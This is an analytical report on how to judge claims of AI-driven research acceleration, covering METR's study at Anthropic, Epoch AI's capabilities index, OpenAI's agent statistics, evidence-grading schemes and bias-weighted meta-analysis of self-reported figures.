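METR's time horizons measure how long a person would need for a task, which is easy to confuse with how long an agent runs. In a passage that the website Ftrain quotes, Anthropic compared METR's figure of nearly five hours with its own records of Claude Code, in which 99.9% of the agent's turns lasted less than about 42 minutes. These figures can both be right, because an agent may do a task much faster than a person would. METR also tests agents without human interaction, while Claude Code stops to ask questions and its users interrupt it.

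OpenAI's unaided success rate looks more comparable, since it also groups tasks by how long they take humans. In October, OpenAI's agents completed an estimated 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help. An agent with a 16-hour time horizon would complete about 64% of six-hour tasks, again assuming a curve like that of Opus 4.5.

This gap of almost 30 points isn't evidence that either organisation misreported anything, because the models come from different companies and the tasks differ. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a defined way to score the result, while OpenAI's researchers give their agents whatever they are working on. People can also step in too early. If a programmer corrects an agent that would have noticed its own mistake ten minutes later, OpenAI counts the task as needing help, but in METR's test the agent would have carried on and passed.

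Nobody can check OpenAI's two headline figures against a time horizon either, because METR's test involves no interventions and its result doesn't depend on how many agents a company runs.

### Epoch AI's Capabilities Index

Epoch AI avoids the problem of timing people by estimating difficulty from the models' own scores. It describes each model by one number, its capability C, and each benchmark by two, a difficulty D and a slope a. The expected score is:

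score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Epoch AI finds the values of C, D and a that best fit all the scores it has collected. No model has to take every benchmark, but the sets of models that take each one must overlap. If several models have taken both an old test and a new one, their scores show how much harder the new one is, so a model that took only the old test can be compared with a model that took only the new one.

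The table shows expected scores for three models on two invented benchmarks, both with a slope of 0.1.

| Capability of the model | Easy benchmark (D = 130) | Hard benchmark (D = 160) |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 73% | 12% |
| 155 | 92% | 38% |
| 170 | 98% | 73% |

The models are 15 points apart. After the second model, the score rises by 35 percentage points on the hard benchmark but by just 6 on the easy one, so anyone who looked only at the easy benchmark would think that progress had nearly stopped.

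The scale has no natural unit, so Epoch AI fixed it by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. In November 2026 its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, reported a record score of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2, and Epoch AI later reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied it. Fable 5.2 is 24 points above GPT-5, a larger gap than the 20 points between GPT-5 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Unlike the hours in METR's test, points on this index have no meaning outside the statistical model that produces them. This matters little for judging which of two AI models is better, but a great deal for judging whether progress is accelerating, because that depends on whether a 15-point step at the top of the scale is as large as one lower down.

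### METR's study at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, used an index of this kind to measure the pace of one company's progress. METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the staff time at the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. Mowshowitz reports that METR saw scores for unreleased models and data on headcount, the efficiency of training methods and spending on agents. The agreed scope of the staff interviews excluded particularly sensitive topics.

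*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) points out that METR did not test the unreleased models itself and had not asked to. The scores therefore come from Anthropic, as does the version of the Epoch index that combines them. If Anthropic's newer models happened to suit the company's internal benchmarks better than its older models did, the index would rise too fast, and METR's analysis would contain the same error.

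METR estimates that Anthropic's scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before then (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). By this measure, the company gained about as much in the past year as in the previous two, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic put its usual growth at about 13.6 points a year. At 1.9 times that rate, its scores would grow about 26 points a year, with an interval from 20 to 38.

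The interval is narrower than the real uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and not the choice of models. Different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR said that most of these alternatives fit the data about equally well. The scale has no natural unit, so an assumption that spreads the hardest tasks further apart also spreads the newest models further apart, which makes recent progress look faster.

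The result is more robust in other respects. METR repeated the analysis with other statistical methods and other benchmarks, and with some models left out. Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that almost every version still gave an estimate of around two. The estimate seems to depend more on how METR stretches the scale than on which data it uses.

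The acceleration was smaller, at 1.4, when METR included models from all developers. According to Bot Mutiny, METR gave two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, which would make its later growth look steeper, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. Rodriguez describes the first possibility as Anthropic catching up. If that is right, part of the 1.9 is a return to the industry's normal pace and will not last. The economist Karthik Tadepalli expected to cast doubt on METR's result, but checking the comparison with public data convinced him.

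### A jump or a lasting change

The philosopher Toby Ord interpreted the scores differently. Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such a run usually brings a one-time jump in ability. After allowing for a jump, Ord found that the scores implied progress only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Rodriguez considers this the strongest criticism of the study.

A one-time jump in capability can look like faster progress when measured over a short period. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the company's earlier trend. If progress then continued at the old rate of 13.6 points a year, the total gain after six months, including the jump, would be 12.6 points instead of 6.8, an apparent speed-up of 1.85 times. That figure would fall to 1.4 after a full year and 1.2 after two years, whereas a real doubling of the pace would still show as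 a doubling.

Later models are therefore the best evidence against Ord's reading. METR had scores for three of the newest, all unreleased, which The Indian Express identifies by the codenames Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Model 2 finished training in July, Model 3 in August or September, and Model 4 in September or October. Brinsa reports that their scores made a lasting change look more plausible than a single jump. However, the three models cover only a few months, and a second large training run could produce a second jump.

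Rodriguez calls Ord's point about the test scores fair, but passes on a reply from the AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris that the scores were just the main evidence Anthropic had allowed METR to publish, not METR's main reason for its conclusion. METR does say that the unpublished evidence made it take the twofold estimate more seriously. This may well be true, but Ord can't examine that evidence.

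METR judged overall that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not be surprising. Most, but not all, of the project's staff agreed. uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German translation of METR's summary, includes METR's reason for having expected otherwise. Research tends to bring diminishing returns and depends on growth in computing power, so a clear acceleration would probably need a remarkable increase in something else. The study is somewhat more credible because its evidence persuaded people who had not expected this result.

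The judgement covers only "well-specified tasks", which have clear instructions and an answer that someone can grade. Deciding which experiment is worth running is not a task of this kind, and progress on such work may have been slower. But an index of gradable tasks can also miss real gains. Rodriguez notes that models' scores in mathematics have not accelerated much, even though AI has recently solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

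### How much of the acceleration came from AI

METR guessed that about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026 came from Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. The guess rests partly on ruling out other causes. METR was confident that the company's computing power for training had not begun to grow faster. According to Rodriguez, hiring, new data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but could not explain why it continued.

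The timing also fits, because the change began around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. One researcher said in an interview that colleagues often used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up, and that they now try far more ideas with AI's help.

This evidence is much weaker than the evidence for the acceleration itself. METR compared Anthropic with its own past, and several things changed there in the same year. One researcher METR interviewed said hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thought causes other than AI had probably played a large part in late 2025, and Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI had contributed. Most of the reasoning behind the 80% is not public.

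Calculating how much AI helps from this figure also takes some arithmetic. If the pace has doubled from 1 to 2 and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, the pace without that help would have been 1.2, so AI has multiplied it by 2 ÷ 1.2, or about 1.67. The full effect must be somewhat larger, since Anthropic's researchers were already using AI before October 2025.

None of these multiples can be compared directly with OpenAI's 3.1 agent-workdays. If a company doubled the number of agents it ran but its models improved no faster, its agent-workday ratio would double and METR's measure would not change.

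### Anthropic's own estimates

Mowshowitz recalls that about six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic estimated the acceleration at 1.5 or more in the system card (the technical document that accompanies a new model) for Claude Opus 5.5. The card for Haiku 5.5 gave about 1.7. According to Infobae, METR's figure of 1.9 was higher because it included newer models that Anthropic had not released.

The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small and well within METR's interval. On a baseline of 13.6 points a year, it is less than 3 points a year, which one or two strong models at the end of the series could produce. But Mowshowitz thinks someone who saw only the public models could have argued that Mythos was a single step and that the pace had otherwise not changed.

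An outsider who uses launch dates will see an acceleration late, even if every published score is accurate, because Anthropic can use a model internally for months before the public learns how good it is, and some models are never released. Brinsa notes that one of the most useful dates METR obtained was the day each model became available to most of the company's employees. These dates let METR place released and unreleased models on one timeline.

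The August risk report is a more troubling case because what Anthropic told the public differed from what it wrote privately at the same time. Publicly, the company said that AI was making its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as it would be without AI. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reported this claim to investors. Brinsa describes the private version as less certain. Anthropic's central estimate was a speedup factor of just under two, which it thought was more likely to be too high than too low, but it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

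METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than the "less than two" in Anthropic's public statement. The criticism is fair because a reader could easily have taken "less than two" to mean 1.3, although nothing in the statement was clearly false.

The wording mattered because Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold at about this point, which Rodriguez describes as two years of progress in one. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published with the larger study, agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's mid-July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Anthropic has since said in a filing for its share sale that it has met the threshold, basing this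 on its current rate of progress and what it expects from its next models.

The table collects the estimates. They don't form a series, because the methods and the models differ.

| Estimate | What it rests on | Acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Opus 5.5 system card | Anthropic's own analysis | at least 1.5 |
| Anthropic, Haiku 5.5 system card | Anthropic's own analysis | about 1.7 |
| METR, from the private August report | One of Anthropic's leading indicators | 1.97 |
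| METR, main benchmark estimate | Anthropic's index, with newer unreleased models | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, wider comparison | Models from all developers | 1.4 |
| Ord | Benchmark scores, allowing for a jump at Mythos | about 1.4 |
| METR, overall judgement | All the evidence, including what Anthropic redacted | about 2 (1.3 to 3) |

METR's main estimate was higher than the ones Anthropic had published, whereas people who distrust self-reported figures usually expect an outsider to find a lower number. But the table also contains two outside estimates of 1.4, lower than the figure in either system card, so the comparison doesn't show that Anthropic's published figures are always too low. They were lower than what Anthropic's own newest data showed.

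### The dispute over the redactions

The report that METR gave Anthropic was about 100 pages long before the redactions. In a defence of the redactions that ETV Bharat reproduces in full, Sam McCandlish goes beyond commercial secrecy and argues that if rivals learned from the details how to go faster, the risks METR is worried about would get worse. He calls the decision a trade-off, thinks Anthropic got it right, and says the company is still weighing it.

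METR recorded Anthropic's reasons but did not endorse them. It wrote that the public must now rely on METR's judgement much more than would be ideal. This reliance is a bigger problem because, according to METR, much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Another group of experts might arrive at 1.4 from the same records.

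McCandlish's argument against publishing the details is reasonable, at least if they are as useful to rivals as he says. It is less convincing as a reason to show them to only one outside group, because a second evaluator or a government body could read the full report in confidence without giving competitors anything. Such a reader could also check whether the hidden evidence answers Ord's objection. Mowshowitz wants the US Congress to subpoena the report, an idea he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper.

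## How kinds of evidence are ranked

METR calculated its estimate of 1.9 from Anthropic's internal data, while OpenAI published its ratio of 3.1 without the underlying numbers. Auditors, doctors and intelligence analysts have compared evidence of unequal quality for decades, and each profession has written rules for doing so. There are no agreed rules for figures about AI agents, but much of the older thinking applies to them.

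### Auditing, medicine and intelligence

An auditor has much the same problem as a reader of OpenAI's statistics, because most of the evidence about a company's accounts comes from the company itself. Two auditing standards, the international ISA 500 and AS 1105 from the US audit regulator, rank evidence by its source and by how directly the auditor obtained it. A bank's letter confirming a balance is more reliable than the company's own ledger, and the ledger is more reliable if the company has effective controls over who can change it. Counting the stock in a warehouse provides better evidence than asking the manager how much is there. Under AS 1105, answers from staff are not enough on their own.

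These rules would be easy to apply to the 3.1 figure. An auditor would take a sample of agent sessions directly from OpenAI's servers, recalculate their running time, and look for agents missing from OpenAI's count, which the company says is incomplete.

The auditing standards also distinguish reliability from relevance. If a customer confirms in writing that it owes a company a million dollars, the letter is strong evidence that the debt exists but little help in judging whether the customer can pay.

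Medical reviewers mostly work from studies that other people have run. Many use the GRADE system (Grading of Recommendations Assessment, Development and Evaluation), which rates the certainty of the combined results as high, moderate, low or very low. Randomised trials start at high and observational studies at low. Reviewers then lower the rating for any of five reasons: flaws in how the studies were run, results that disagree, too little data, a poor match with the question, or signs that unfavourable results went unpublished. They can raise it if the effect is very large, if bigger doses have bigger effects, or if the likely biases would have made the effect look smaller. A flawed trial can therefore be rated below a good observational study.

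GRADE rates each outcome separately, so the same trials may provide high-certainty evidence that a drug lowers blood pressure but low-certainty evidence that it prevents strokes. An agent-workday ratio is a bit like blood pressure, since people care about it mainly as a sign of something else.

The Admiralty code, which NATO forces use for intelligence reports, gives the source a letter and the content a number. The letters run from A (completely reliable) to E (unreliable), with F for a source that nobody can judge. The numbers run from 1 (confirmed by other sources) to 5 (improbable), with 6 for content that nobody can judge. A report from an unreliable informant gets an E1 if other sources confirm it. OpenAI's figure of 3.1 might get a 2, "probably true", because it fits the company's other data, but it can't get a 1, because those data all come from OpenAI. The code has a known weakness: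 analysts tend to give matching grades, such as A1 or C3, because they judge the content partly by who supplied it. The second rating therefore adds less than it should.

### Rankings made for AI

Most of the schemes designed for AI rate what an outsider could see. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines three access levels for people who test models before release. At AL1, evaluators can send the model requests and read its answers and written reasoning, and the developer gives them basic information about training, safeguards and its own tests. At AL2, they can also fine-tune the model and see the probability the model assigned to each word of its output. At AL3, they can examine the model's internal workings and read the developer's full test reports. AL1 and AL2 call for at least 20 working days,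 and AL3 calls for more.

The levels are meant to define the "appropriate" access that the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI requires but doesn't define. Outside evaluators have often had too little access. Those who evaluated Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, had about a week. Charnock and colleagues also argue that one kind of access can't replace another, because some hidden flaws are very hard to find from a model's answers even for someone who has seen all its training data.

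These levels help in judging a capability test, but even AL3 would not let anyone check OpenAI's two headline figures. AL3's list covers training data, agent software, test reports and safeguards, while the 3.1 figure depends on usage logs and staff hours, and the intervention rate depends on records of what people typed to their agents.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels that are closer to what a reader of such figures needs. They describe how confident readers can be in an audit, which depends largely on how much the auditors had to take on trust. AAL-1 is the best of current practice, and auditors at this level still rely heavily on what the company tells them. At AAL-2 they see more internal information and assess the whole company instead of a single system. At AAL-4 they could rule out any serious deception by the company,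 but neither AAL-3 nor AAL-4 is feasible yet. The paper recommends AAL-1 as a baseline and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. Brundage heads AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute. Several of the many co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would be natural candidates to carry out such audits.

Two of the proposal's rules suit agent statistics well. Auditors should be free to choose what they measure, so they do more than confirm a number the company picked. Their findings should also expire once the assumptions behind them no longer hold. A verified ratio for August 2026 would expire when OpenAI's staff moved to tools that the company's logs don't cover. But the proposal concerns claims about safety and security, so auditors would probably check a productivity figure only if a company used it to support such a claim, as Anthropic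 did with its survey of 16 staff.

Databases of test results use a much simpler system. Reuel and colleagues' database labels a result first-party if the developer reported it, third-party if an outsider did, and collaborative if the two worked together. The label is self-reported, and it doesn't distinguish careful outside tests from careless ones. The right label isn't always obvious. For example, METR conducted its study at Anthropic, but two Anthropic researchers spent substantial time on it.

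Reuel and colleagues therefore show the label next to other information, such as whether a result comes with the basic settings needed to repeat it. Of about 50,000 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one of those settings, so readers could rarely check a result even if it had a third-party label.

Raza, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, separate two judgements, much as the Admiralty code does. Their scheme gives the AI system scores from 0 to 4 and separately assesses whether the test was valid, reliable and reproducible. If benchmark contamination reaches 0.40 on their measure, the scheme discards the result and records the ability as not measured, rather than as zero. They have not yet tested the scheme in practice.

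### Access and the right to publish

Outsiders gained much more access during 2026, but this improves the public evidence only if they can publish what they learn.

On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. The six members have company computers, office space and internal tools, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). They can't access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified, as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, other METR researchers have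 no access to the team's work, even if they work with Anthropic on different projects.

NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* describes three tiers of evaluators, with METR alone at the top. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but, like METR, can publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity group SecureBio, need Anthropic's permission to publish. NDTV also reports experts' concern that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers.

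METR's November study of Anthropic's pace was a separate project under looser terms, which let the company redact any non-public information. The newer terms might not have preserved much of the missing evidence, because Anthropic considers details of computing power and training commercially sensitive, and these may well be what it removed. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. By contrast, METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, on a pilot with four developers, states that the redactions hid nothing important to its conclusions, apart from noted exceptions. Such disclosures help readers tell whether a redaction removed only a detail or part of the reasoning behind a conclusion.

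According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, the company has let outside teams test early versions of its models with their own methods since GPT-4. Its November agreements with four embedded assessors go further, but under Apollo's terms OpenAI may still remove confidential evidence, so the public could get an unwelcome conclusion without the evidence for it.

MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* describes an August 2026 trial in which AVERI ran Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on safety prompts that Google could not see, while the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) stayed hidden from AVERI. Both sides approved the code in advance. The encrypted prompts and weights were then combined in a secure enclave, a protected part of a computer that shields data even from the machine's operator. Only AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers.

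The pilot fell short of its design because some of Google's code remained closed to inspection and Google's own services signed and checked the record meant to prove the enclave genuine. AVERI took no payment for the work, though it accepts free use of models from several developers, including Google DeepMind. The more important limit for the public is that AVERI reported its results to Google in confidence and nobody published a score, so the pilot demonstrated a method without adding to the public evidence about Gemini.

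The same technique might work for agent statistics. An outsider's program could calculate the agent-workday ratio from OpenAI's logs and payroll inside an enclave, without the outsider seeing either. This would establish how the program counted subagents and waiting time. It would not reveal whether OpenAI had left some agents out of the logs, because an enclave guarantees only which code ran.

### A five-tier ladder

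None of these schemes covers the full range of evidence, from controlled trials to Slack polls. The ranking below combines them and is not an established standard. Its order comes mainly from auditing, and the right-hand column lists what a reader still has to take on trust.

| Tier | Kind of evidence | What the reader must trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Outside measurement with published method and data | That the outsider did what the method describes |
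| 2 | Outside analysis of the developer's records | That the records are complete and the outsider read them well |
| 3 | Developer's figure with method and data | That the data are genuine and complete |
| 4 | Developer's figure without data | The data, the counting rules and the arithmetic |
| 5 | Staff estimates and anecdotes | People's judgement of their own work |

The order of tiers 2 and 3 is debatable. When a developer publishes its data, thousands of people can look for mistakes, whereas only one group may ever see private records. But that group can ask for things the developer would not have chosen to publish. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* lists the material METR received for its review of Anthropic's February risk report, including five passages missing from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions.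 METR later found that Anthropic's public statement about its acceleration was less informative than its private one, which nobody could have discovered by checking the published data.

As in GRADE, each result starts at its tier and moves down one for each serious problem. Serious problems include redaction that hides the reasons for a conclusion, a very small or self-selected sample, an answer that changes greatly with the analyst's assumptions, and a result that predates changes to the tools. A problem that already defines the tier doesn't count again.

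A result ranks higher if a second team reaches it with different data, or if it appears despite biases that should have hidden it. In METR's repeat of its productivity trial, programmers held back the tasks that AI would have sped up most, so a large time saving would have deserved extra trust if the trial had found one. Results that go against a developer's own interest might also deserve more trust, but they are hard to identify because developers have reasons to report both high and low figures.

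OpenAI's agent-workday ratio belongs in tier 4. It would move up to tier 3 if OpenAI published the agent hours and human workdays behind it and explained how it counts subagents and waiting time. It would move up to tier 2 if an outsider recalculated it from the logs.

The intervention rate is also in tier 4. The missing definition and the untested classifier already keep it out of tier 3, so they don't lower it further. It is still the weaker of the two because it depends on judgement as well as logs.

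METR's study at Anthropic starts in tier 2, but its two main results rank lower. The estimate of 1.9 drops to tier 3 because it depends so heavily on METR's assumptions. METR's guess that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration drops two tiers, to tier 4, because most of the reasoning is hidden and the visible part relies on judgements that Anthropic's staff disagreed about. Although METR is an independent evaluator, its guess ranks level with OpenAI's 3.1 because in both cases the public has a number but can't retrace how it was reached.

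METR's 2025 trial of AI tools starts in tier 1 because METR randomised the tasks, timed the work and published its method and data. It drops to tier 2 because it included only 16 programmers, and to tier 3 as evidence about current agents because of its age.

Anthropic's March poll of 130 staff is in tier 5. METR's survey of 349 technical workers is harder to place, because an outsider ran it and published the questions. Tiers apply to claims rather than whole documents, so the survey can be in more than one. It would be tier 1 evidence of what people believe about their productivity, but its response rate of about 2% lowers it to tier 2. It is only tier 5 evidence of how productive they are.

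### When a lower tier answers the question better

The main objection to any such ranking is that it can place strong but irrelevant evidence above weak evidence that addresses the reader's question. For example, the 2025 trial ranks above the 3.1 figure even after dropping two tiers. But the trial studied 16 programmers using tools from early 2025, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI's agents were running in August 2026. The 3.1 figure is an answer to that question.

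Age is better treated as part of a second rating, directness, which stays separate from the tier, just as auditors separate relevance from reliability. The trial measures the tools of early 2025 as well today as when METR published it, and only the question people want to ask has changed. Its tier should therefore not be lowered further, and without the deduction for age, the trial returns to tier 2.

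Directness is judged relative to a stated question. Evidence is direct if it measures the quantity in question, for the right people and with the right tools. It is partial if it measures the same or a closely related quantity but something else differs, and indirect if it measures a different quantity. The table rates the evidence for three questions: how long OpenAI's agents ran in August 2026, how much more Anthropic's researchers produced with AI in March, and how far AI had sped up the improvement of Anthropic's models by October.

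| Evidence | Tier | OpenAI's agent hours | Anthropic researchers' output | Pace of Anthropic's models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's ratio | 4 | Direct | Indirect | Indirect |
| OpenAI's intervention rate | 4 | Indirect | Indirect | Indirect |
| METR's estimate of 1.9 | 3 | Indirect | Indirect | Partial |
| METR's guess of 80% | 4 | Indirect | Indirect | Direct |
| METR's 2025 trial | 2 | Indirect | Partial | Indirect |
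| Anthropic's March poll | 5 | Indirect | Direct | Indirect |

For each of these questions, the only direct evidence is in tier 4 or 5. The estimate of 1.9 is only partial evidence for the last question because it includes acceleration from every cause, not just AI. The intervention rate is indirect evidence for all of the questions, though it would be direct evidence of how often people step in at OpenAI.

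The trial also helps show how far to trust polls like Anthropic's, because its participants misjudged their own speed. Neither rating reflects this use.

Rating tier and directness separately stops an old trial from displacing a current figure, but it doesn't settle which to believe when they conflict. There is no natural way to rank a direct answer in tier 5 against a partial one in tier 2. Directness is also partly a matter of judgment. Someone who thinks nearly all of Anthropic's acceleration came from AI could reasonably call the 1.9 figure direct.

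Both ratings also apply to only one figure at a time. OpenAI's ratio, its spending data and Epoch AI's growth rate for that spending all depend on OpenAI's own records, so they are not independent pieces of evidence, and a fault in those records could affect all three.

The two ratings also don't show what a developer measured but didn't publish. If OpenAI tracked ten statistics about its agents and published the two it liked best, an outsider could confirm both and raise them to tier 2 without learning about the other eight. Medical reviewers can look for missing results by comparing published trials with public registers, where researchers record trials before they start. AI developers have no such register for their internal statistics.

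## How much weight each kind of evidence should carry

Ranking two figures shows which deserves more trust, but not how much more. Medical statisticians have methods for estimating the difference, because the studies they combine also vary in quality and relevance. According to *Bayesian workflow for bias-adjustment model in meta-analysis*, sorting studies by their risk of bias is only a preliminary step. Statisticians then have to estimate how large the bias is and adjust for it.

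### Turning ranks into weights

Turner, Spiegelhalter and colleagues (2009), in *Bias modelling in evidence synthesis*, treat a reported result as the sum of three parts:

report = true value + bias + sampling error

Sampling error is chance variation, which shrinks as the number of people or tasks grows. Bias is the error that would remain with unlimited data, such as the optimism of staff who rate their own productivity. Nobody knows the exact bias of a given report, so analysts describe it with two numbers. They subtract the expected bias from the report, and they use a variance (the square of the standard deviation) to express how far the real bias might be from what they expected. The report's weight in the combined estimate is then:

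weight = 1 ÷ (bias variance + sampling variance)

Each tier of the five-tier ladder would have its own expected bias and bias variance. Turner and colleagues also allow for external bias, which arises when a study covers different people, treatments or outcomes from the ones in question, so the same formula can account for directness. For a question about today's agents, an old but careful trial would have a small bias variance for its flaws and a large one for its age.

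Suppose a company reports that AI has tripled the pace of some part of its work, while an outsider estimates that the same work is 1.9 times as fast. The calculation uses logarithms so that reporting double the truth counts as an error of the same size as reporting half of it. Similar self-reports have averaged 1.5 times the true value, with a standard deviation of 0.4 on the logarithmic scale, so a particular report could plausibly be anywhere from 0.7 times the true value (an understatement) to 3.3 times.

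| | Self-report | Outside estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Reported value | 3 | 1.9 |
| Value after dividing by expected inflation | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Bias variance | 0.4² = 0.16 | 0 |
| Sampling variance | 0.1² = 0.01 | 0.16² = 0.026 |
| Weight | 5.9 | 39 |
| Share of total weight | 13% | 87% |

The weighted average of the logarithms is 0.13 × 0.69 + 0.87 × 0.64 = 0.65, which converts back to a combined estimate of 1.9. An analyst who ignored bias and considered only sampling error would give the self-report 72% of the weight and get 2.6.

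If the company polled an unlimited number of staff, the self-report's sampling variance would fall to zero, but its share of the weight would rise only from 13% to 14%, because more respondents don't make the answers less optimistic. Adjusting for bias therefore makes the most difference to large, precise studies. When Turner and colleagues combined eight studies of an injection for pregnant women, a first round of adjustments cut the information in the largest study to about a quarter of its original amount.

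Setting the outsider's bias variance to zero gives the outsider's estimate too much weight. The standard deviation of 0.16 roughly matches METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8 for Anthropic, but that interval leaves out the uncertainty from METR's own assumptions. Adding a bias standard deviation of 0.2 to account for those assumptions would raise the self-report's share of the weight to 28%. Sometimes the direction of an outsider's bias is known. For example, METR's repeated productivity trial probably understated the gain from AI, so its expected inflation should be below 1.

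The formula gives an answer even when averaging makes no sense. If the company had reported a factor of twelve instead of three, the combined estimate would be 2.3, but the two adjusted figures would be more than three standard deviations apart. With a gap that large, they most likely measure different things.

### What developers leave out

These weights apply only to figures a reader can see. Turner and colleagues don't model unpublished results and advise dealing with that problem first.

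Suppose a developer publishes a figure with probability 0.9 if it looks good and 0.3 if it looks bad. Publication alone then triples the odds that the figure looks good. If the developer tracks ten statistics, five good and five bad, it will publish 4.5 good ones and 1.5 bad ones on average. Three quarters of the published figures will then look good, even if every one is accurate.

Choosing which result to publish can also inflate a single number. If a developer measures the same quantity in ten equally defensible ways, each with an independent random error of 0.1 on the logarithmic scale, and publishes the highest result, that result will be about 17% too high on average.

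In the first example, silence is more informative than publication. The developer withholds a good figure one time in ten and a bad one seven times in ten, so silence cuts the odds of a good figure to a seventh of what they were. In 1981, the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently took this reasoning to its limit. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom concluded that buyers will expect any information a salesman withholds to be unfavourable.

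Suppose five developers know that their agents' success rates are 90%, 80%, 70%, 60% and 50%. If none of them publishes, customers who know the range will assume the average, 70%, for each. The developers with 90% and 80% therefore gain by publishing. Customers then assume 60% for the remaining three, so the developer with 70% publishes too, and then the one with 60%. Only the developer with 50% stays silent, and customers can work out its rate.

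Dranove and Jin's review of the economic research, *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, lists the strong assumptions this result requires. Publishing has to be free, sellers have to know their own quality, and buyers have to be attentive and draw the right conclusion when a seller publishes nothing. Restaurants, for example, didn't usually show customers their hygiene reports until regulations required it.

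The cost of publishing can by itself stop the process early. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015) summarises a model by Robert Verrecchia in which this cost leads managers to publish only results above a threshold. If the cost to each of the five developers is equivalent to 12 percentage points, the developer with 70% stays silent, because publishing would gain it only 10. A silent developer's score could then be anywhere from 50% to 70%.

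For AI companies, the main drawback of disclosure is that it helps competitors. OpenAI (2026) says it must balance transparency against protecting "security and proprietary information". A company that has found a much faster way to do research may have the most to lose by explaining it. Anthropic's redactions in METR's report are therefore weak evidence that the hidden material was unfavourable.

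A company's silence about a figure also reveals little when outsiders can't tell whether the figure exists. Dye's *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (1985) used this uncertainty to explain why managers withhold information even when disclosing it would not hurt their firm's earnings. Google and Anthropic appear never to have published an agent-workday ratio, but they may never have calculated one. A missing report from one of OpenAI's four outside assessors would reveal more, because OpenAI has announced those assessments.

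Outside findings can also go unpublished. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that none of the 12 developers' safety policies it examined committed to letting outsiders write their reports independently and without suppression. Anthropic's October 2026 agreement with METR now rules out a veto over METR's reports. Where a developer can block a report, the published outside estimates may be as selective as the developer's own. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) also notes that when assessors' findings stay private, the public can't judge the scope or quality of the review, and the developer faces no public pressure to fix serious problems.

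A good reason for secrecy makes withheld evidence less suspicious, but no easier to check. In the bias model, it lowers the expected bias but doesn't change the variance. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) proposes a similar rule for papers at a leading AI conference. Researchers would normally release their materials, or show them to a confidential panel if release would be dangerous. If they did neither, their paper could still appear, but with a visible label and more limited claims.

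Dranove and Jin describe research suggesting that companies might measure less if they have to publish everything they measure. For example, a drug company that has to publish every finding on side effects has a reason to run fewer studies of them. Requiring AI developers to publish all their measurements might have the same effect.

### Statements against interest

People rarely tell lies that make them look bad, so damaging admissions usually deserve more weight. Suppose a company wants to look productive. When its gain from AI is small, it admits this half the time and claims a large gain 40% of the time. When the gain is large, it says so 80% of the time and reports a small one only 5% of the time. A claim of a large gain then doubles the odds that the gain is large, while an admission of a small gain multiplies the odds that it is small by ten.

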